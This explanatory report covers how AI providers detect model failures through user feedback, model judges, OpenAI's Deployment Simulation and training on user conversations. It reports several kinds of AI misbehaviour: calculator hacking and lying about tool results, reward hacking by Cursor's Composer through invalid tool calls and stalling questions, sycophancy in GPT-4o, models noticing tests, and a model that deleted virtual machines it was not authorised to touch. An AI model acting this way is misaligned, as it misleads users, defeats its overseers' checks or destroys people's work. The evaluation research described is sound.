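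Users can report a filter's mistakes too, but only if they know it has acted. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Users could see the switch, and Anthropic had expected many harmless questions to trigger it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced switches by about 85% in testing. That figure doesn't measure the filter's accuracy, but Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests.

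Another Fable 5 safeguard restricted help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic did not tell users about it at first, so someone who got a poor answer because of it would probably have blamed the model. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Customers may also just leave. The founder of one company says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. The provider would see this in its data only as falling usage.

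### Why tests written in advance miss these failures

A test can only check for problems that its developers anticipated, under conditions they thought to reproduce. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from spring 2026 that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made earlier changes. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' own use of the product all failed to catch the bug.

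Anthropic also told Claude to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic credits user reports with identifying these problems, though at first it could hardly tell the reports from normal variation in feedback.

A fault can also go unnoticed when the model works around it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of earlier bugs, which the company's tests missed partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy practices also made users' reports harder to investigate.

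Some problems become visible only across many conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. A single mention is harmless, so no test failed. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated and found that ChatGPT was using the word 175% more than before the model's launch. Production traffic later helped OpenAI find the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors when it trained that personality, and the habit had spread to the rest of the model.

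### What a search by mood misses

Many users say nothing when a model fails them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. Of those, 79% had no clear sign from the user that anything was wrong, 12% had a visible failure, and the rest were mixed. Often the user left or accepted a confident wrong answer. Visible failures were most common in software development, where users can often tell that something doesn't work.

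This is partly because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to react. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and when Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most failures were still invisible. But nobody replied to the new answers, so the result doesn't show whether people using newer models complain more or less.

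Users sometimes approve of conversations that could mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had the potential to seriously distort a user's beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

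Users also gave above-average ratings when the conversation showed signs that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs of regret. A search for unhappy users would therefore tend to find people who regretted acting on the advice but miss people who still believed something false. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, so they may not represent all users.

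### When the judge makes the same mistake

A provider could have models judge calm conversations too, but a judge may miss the same errors as the model it is checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. Sheahan used GPT-5 to judge answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 itself.

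Suppose two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.25, both accept 8%. That was the average correlation between models' written answers that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found among 15 open-weight models.

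Using a judge from another developer may help only a little. In one comparison based on the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered.

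Adding more judges has a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the errors of the most accurate models were even more closely related.

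Users' reactions are valuable because they don't come from a model. A model judge that read the Excel request the way ChatGPT did would have approved the code, but the user's reply revealed the mistake. To catch failures that users don't notice, a provider needs another outside check, such as expert review of a random sample that includes conversations in which the user showed no frustration.

### Why OpenAI doesn't treat mood as a target

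Sheahan describes mood as a way to choose which conversations to examine more closely, and says that OpenAI does not treat it as a goal. The distinction matters because a correct answer can upset people. A lawyer may be annoyed, for example, if the model tells her that her client's favourite clause is unenforceable. If the provider uses mood only to find conversations to review, her annoyance leads to one unnecessary check. Rewarding the model for keeping her cheerful would teach it to tell her the clause was fine.

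In 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training an update to GPT-4o, and the model became excessively agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had generally looked good, as had trials with a small number of users.

Rewarding a model for keeping users in a good mood would also make their moods an unreliable way to find failures. The model could learn to keep people happy while giving them wrong answers. Fewer users would then get upset, and the provider could easily mistake that for progress.

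Using mood only for searching reduces this risk but may not remove it. If a provider repeatedly finds and fixes the mistakes that annoy people, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones people don't notice.

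## Testing an unreleased model on past conversations

A search for unhappy users finds a mistake only after it has affected someone. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for finding mistakes earlier, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an existing model and has a model it is considering for release, called the candidate, write the next reply. Before any customer uses the candidate, OpenAI can then count how often it misbehaves.

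Before releasing a model, providers test it mostly on prompts that people or other models have written for testing, or on real prompts that an earlier model handled badly. These tests show how a model handles difficult prompts, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. A model that fails on 10% of a deliberately hard set might fail on one ordinary request in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The tests also cover only problems that their designers thought of, and models can often recognise them as tests and may behave differently as a result.

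### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps.

1. **Sample past conversations.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to plan a trip to Lisbon, then asked what 18% of €640 is. If the sampling picks the second message, the researchers keep the travel plan and the sum but delete ChatGPT's answer to the sum.
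2. **Regenerate the reply.** The candidate model answers the last message in a setting that resembles the real product, with tools such as web search.
3. **Search for new faults.** Other models look through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast the rates.** The researchers add any new faults to their list and fix the instructions for the model that grades each one. If 20 out of 100,000 replies misreport what a tool did, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
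5. **Check after release.** The same grader goes through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, and nobody responds to it, so searching for annoyed users wouldn't work. The method also can't show how a conversation would have developed. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

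### How OpenAI tested the method

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and an automated process removed account links and identifying details before the conversations were used.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as extremist propaganda. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. To judge these nine, the grader also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

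GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so a forecast can match the measured rate and still be wrong about how common a problem is. If the grader overlooked half of all invented facts, the forecast and the measured rate would both be half as high as they should be.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

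### Forecasting whether a problem will grow

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its launch decisions. It covers nine of the prohibited-content categories, which gives 27 changes over three releases:

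| Size of the actual change | Changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong were in extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted neither an increase nor a decrease, which the researchers counted as an error. The simulation avoided this problem because it uses ordinary traffic and doesn't need a separate set of prompts for each fault.

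The 92% applies to changes that turned out to be large, but before a release a provider knows only which changes the simulation forecasts to be large. Based on the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues published, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is still a good result, though 12 cases is a small sample.

### Forecasting the rate itself

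According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, and any method that could tell common problems from rare ones would produce a high correlation.

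A harder test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change, so that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Overall, it didn't. The researchers scored each forecast with

score = −[f × ln(p) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, f is the actual rate and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers swapped the two methods' scores within categories in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had in reality (p = 0.66). A result below 5% would have counted as evidence that it was better.

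This score gives common problems more weight, and three categories largely decided the result:

| Rate per 100,000 replies | Simulation's forecast | No change (GPT-5.2's rate) | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success in the category of lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure in the category of fabricated facts. Its gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out too, so without calculator hacking the two methods would have performed almost equally well.

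The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The weaker result for small changes is partly unavoidable, since assuming no change can't be far wrong when little changes. But a provider that relies on that assumption will never predict that a new model is worse than the old one.

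Williams and colleagues also converted the Challenging Prompts results into forecast rates for GPT-5.4. The simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which made those forecasts stronger. With the original pre-release forecasts, p was 0.13. They also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

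### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. Someone who asks for 18% of €640 may well get the right answer, but may also believe that the model looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training in a way the developers did not intend.

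When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using older conversations, their automated search found calculator hacking. The new model introduced this behaviour, so the method can reveal faults that were absent from the original conversations. However, the researchers already knew about calculator hacking, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour they tracked in GPT-5.1. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. They call the result limited evidence that the search would catch other faults.

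OpenAI's simulation forecast that the problem would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

The error could have arisen because people brought different requests to GPT-5.4 or because the simulation differed from the real product. To find out which, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. The requests were now the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

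Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably especially sensitive to the mismatch because it depends on how the model uses one particular tool.

Changes in what people ask caused smaller errors. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during these periods. The researchers had sampled from each model's whole period of use, and now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

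### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Tools are a much bigger problem for coding agents, which may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The files have usually changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems is a poor solution because it could delete data or leak secrets, which are the harms the test is meant to forecast.

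OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools. When the candidate runs a command, the simulating model writes what the computer would probably have returned. The researchers tried this with GPT-5.5 as the candidate, on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4.

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one, so a perfect simulation would fool it half the time. With no extra help for the model playing the tools, the judge chose the simulated ending in only 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave that model:

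- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response when the candidate ran the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run many commands for real
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the simulated ending won 49.5% of the time. The researchers had improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still spot differences. In later simulations with newer models, the simulated ending won about 42% of the time.

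A better sign is that the amount of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions matched that in the real ones, roughly within the margin of error. But OpenAI included only sessions for which it had the complete code. An agent's work in a customer's database or email account would be harder to recreate, because the provider has no copy of the data.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it:

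| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

Conventional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

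In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had originally taken part in. A candidate model normally continues an older model's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may be because Astra suspects tests more often in general. OpenAI considers the judge's comparison of real and simulated endings more informative than these rates.

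Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in this simulation, 53% fewer than the 73 that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, received on the same tasks. The gap was similar, at about 57%, without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of being aware that it was being tested. That makes it less likely that Astra was only behaving well for the test. But this check would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing so in its reasoning.

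### How rare a fault the method can find

If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, this chance is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of cases. With three expected cases, the chance is 95%. A provider therefore has to simulate about 3 ÷ p conversations to be 95% sure of seeing a fault.

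| How often the fault occurs | Conversations simulated | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 | 95% |

A simulation of a million conversations would miss a one-in-ten-million fault about nine times out of ten, yet the fault would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations after release. That hardly matters if the fault is a slightly wrong recipe, but the provider needs other tests to find faults such as helping with a serious attack. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations so far to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

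The table's figures also hold only if the search recognises the fault every time it appears. If it catches only half the cases, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%. When Williams and colleagues looked for new faults in real GPT-5.4 traffic, they more cautiously assumed that their search would reliably find a fault only if it appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, a fault with a rate of 0.0029% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new faults, so they concluded that there were probably none above that rate.

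Providers can do better by simulating more of the conversations in which a fault is more likely. Suppose a one-in-ten-million fault happens only when users ask the model to delete files, and these requests make up 1% of traffic. The fault then affects 1 in 100,000 of them. A simulation of a million such requests would produce about ten cases, and the provider could divide the resulting rate by 100 to estimate the rate for all traffic. However, the provider has to know which kinds of request are more likely to trigger the fault.

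Past conversations also contain few requests of the kinds that people have given up on, such as the scanned leases, so a simulation would barely test the new model on them. It would also barely test abilities that the old model lacked.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they don't have a provider's recent traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that OpenAI also used to check its classifiers. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with actual rates in ChatGPT.

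The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were also right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. Such forecasts would give a regulator a rough idea of which problems are common, but they are too inaccurate to detect a modest change between two models.

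Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. In a related analysis with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a much larger effect in one category, with errors in forecasting how often a model conceals its uncertainty roughly tripling. This is presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

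WildChat did much worse on agent-related problems. For six categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model little chance to misreport the results of a long task. However, WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real traffic did.

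Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that relies on invented scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. But an OpenAI model judged the replies, and it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, though both judges could share the same bias. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may also be less accurate for other companies' products. Those companies would have to compare it with their own traffic to find out.

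### How OpenAI uses the forecasts

OpenAI now publishes simulation results when it releases major models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, the model before it, so that errors affecting both simulations partly cancel out. OpenAI forecast that replies with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It decided that the increase did not materially change the overall risk, and released the model.

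These changes may be partly noise. OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and did not adjust it for the number of categories, so up to about one category in ten could appear to change when nothing had. The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulation had missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

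The fifth step has been hard to keep up. OpenAI made sensible improvements to its simulation after publishing its forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the changes were too large for it to check those forecasts fairly. It could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old simulation and running it once more after each release.

Simulations of employees' coding sessions have roughly predicted real behaviour at least once. They suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and deleted work on them. OpenAI uses these results to judge risks inside the company and doesn't treat them as a direct measure of safety for customers.

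### What the forecasts mean for business customers

The main study left out traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, probably in part because contracts limit what OpenAI may do with business data. It also left out conversations with attached files, because OpenAI's software couldn't process them.

All of Tarnfield's contract reviews would have been excluded because they arrive through the API. Unlike a typical chat, they usually include a long document and detailed instructions. A forecast that a model will fabricate facts in 127 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies therefore doesn't help much in estimating how often it will invent a clause in a lease. The WildChat results show how badly forecasts can fail when the test conversations are unlike the real work. None of the 20 categories covers overlooking a clause, which is probably the mistake Tarnfield worries about most.

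Tarnfield could run its own simulation if the provider gave it early access to the candidate model. It has the past requests and its own instructions, and it may know which findings the lawyers corrected. If its clients allowed it to reuse 3,000 past reviews, it would have a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least one review in 1,000. It could then tell the provider how often each fault occurred without sharing any contracts.

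## Training models on user conversations and ratings

A provider can correct faults it finds in simulations or live traffic by training its next model on user conversations, if its terms with users allow this. It can have the model imitate good replies, reward it for replies that users liked, or treat users' follow-up messages as corrections. It can also retrain every few hours, so the model keeps learning from people's reactions to its latest version.

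### Imitating good replies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce a given reply, token by token. It helps only if the replies are better than what the model would have written itself. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the logged replies in WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations rich in user feedback. Qwen's score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to everyday requests, and from 58.1% to 51.2% on a knowledge test. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

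A provider can avoid this by choosing which replies to train on. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a real prompt, a second model scores them, and the provider trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

Companies can also train a model to imitate its users. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a code-completion tool at Tencent. The system records the text on either side of a developer's cursor, waits until the developer has moved on, and treats the code now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. Another model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion. Developers accepted 35.7% of suggestions after the model was trained this way, up from 25.7% before training, and performance was still improving as the team added data.

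Tarnfield's provider couldn't easily copy this method, because the equivalent of the finished code is the contract the client eventually signs, and the lawyer probably edits that in another program.

### Learning a reward from ratings

Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users don't rate most replies, so providers train a reward model to predict how users would rate them and use its predictions as the scores.

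*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models for Meta's AI assistant using the heart emoji that people can attach to a message. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which a tenth had a heart.

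They then trained three versions of a model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the predicted hearts had a different weight in each. Meta tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
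| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn, while the user was still typing. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal.

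The same reward model worked well as a test. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. A provider can therefore use ratings to compare models even when the ratings make a poor training target.

Another Meta team gave users' behaviour a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so it based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. It also predicted whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to choose replies for the model to imitate.

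Every version released after the public launch increased engagement except version 12, one of eight. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on a reward score based on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on one based on internal conversations. Engaged users also put less effort into their chats than before. The model had overfitted, learning the quirks of the reward model instead of what people liked. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

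### Treating the next message as a correction

People correct a model much more often than they praise it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. Users tried again and indicated what had been wrong or missing in 26.5% of the messages, and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%.

Jin and colleagues had a model use these corrections to rewrite its replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original. They had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A second method summarised each user's preferences and had a reward model pick the best and worst of 64 replies based on those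 preferences. It won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, more than any alternative they tried, but much of the training signal came from an existing reward model rather than from the users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues need neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Their method, self-distillation from user interactions, relies on the fact that a model often answers better once it has the user's complaint in front of it. Imagine that a lawyer asks for a yes or no on whether a lease renews automatically. The model replies "Yes, the lease renews every year", and she writes back that she wanted only yes or no. The method then takes four steps:

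1. It calculates how probable each token of the original reply was, given the conversation up to the lawyer's question.
2. It adds her complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new reply.
3. For each token, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
4. It trains the model to make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely, when the model has only the question.

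In symbols, the score for token i is

Aᵢ = ln p(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − ln p(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where x is the conversation up to the question, y is the reply, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before token i, and o is the user's next message. With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Token and next message | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", followed by the complaint | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
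| The comma after "Yes", followed by the complaint | 60% | 2% | −3.40 |
| The same comma, followed by an unrelated question | 60% | 59% | −0.02 |

The model learns to stop after "Yes". If the lawyer had moved on to something else, the model would have learned almost nothing, which is what should happen. The method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. Here the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher is also given the user's next message.

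Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which gave about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. They repeated the training with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat:

| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
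| Hard mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, and they nearly disappear when the conversations are not selected. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the method raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.2 points but lowered the mathematics and coding score by 1.2. Still, it improved most scores, whereas imitation training on the same data had badly damaged Qwen3-4B. A provider might get more from its own traffic, because the WildChat replies came from other companies' models and the method works most naturally on a model's own replies.

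The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model towards whatever the person in the conversation wants. This is a strength when a user corrects a mistake, but a user who insists on a misleading answer produces the same kind of signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish the two cases.

### Which corrections to learn from

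Even an honest correction may be wrong for other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then asks for it to be vegan, the model shouldn't learn that all pasta is vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model review real feedback, and it judged that slightly under half should apply to every future user with the same question.

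In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each follow-up message into parts and check whether a fully correct answer to the original request had to include each part. If it did, as with the correction of a factual error, the model learns the correction as its default behaviour. If the part was optional, as with a request for a kitchen analogy, a separate add-on learns when such a refinement is appropriate. The model learns nothing from unrelated or contradictory parts.

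Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, propose a way to train models on user feedback that may be wrong. Feedback that differs sharply from a model's predictions may contain knowledge the model lacks, or it may be mistaken, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Their system has the model predict how users will want an answer improved, then compares the prediction with what they asked for. When the two are close, it trains an add-on that answers directly. When they are far apart, it trains an add-on that only criticises a draft, so bad feedback can do less damage. The drawback is that the same caution applies to the feedback from which the model could learn most.

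### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns developers' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases the result if it passes a set of tests. Because the cycle is short, developers are reacting to almost the same model as the one being trained.

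In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

Cursor's Composer model also learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits dropped until the staff noticed and changed the reward.

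Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, because real users want working code. That is true only if the reward reflects what users want. The clarifying questions earned no penalty, and Cursor discovered them through its monitoring.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

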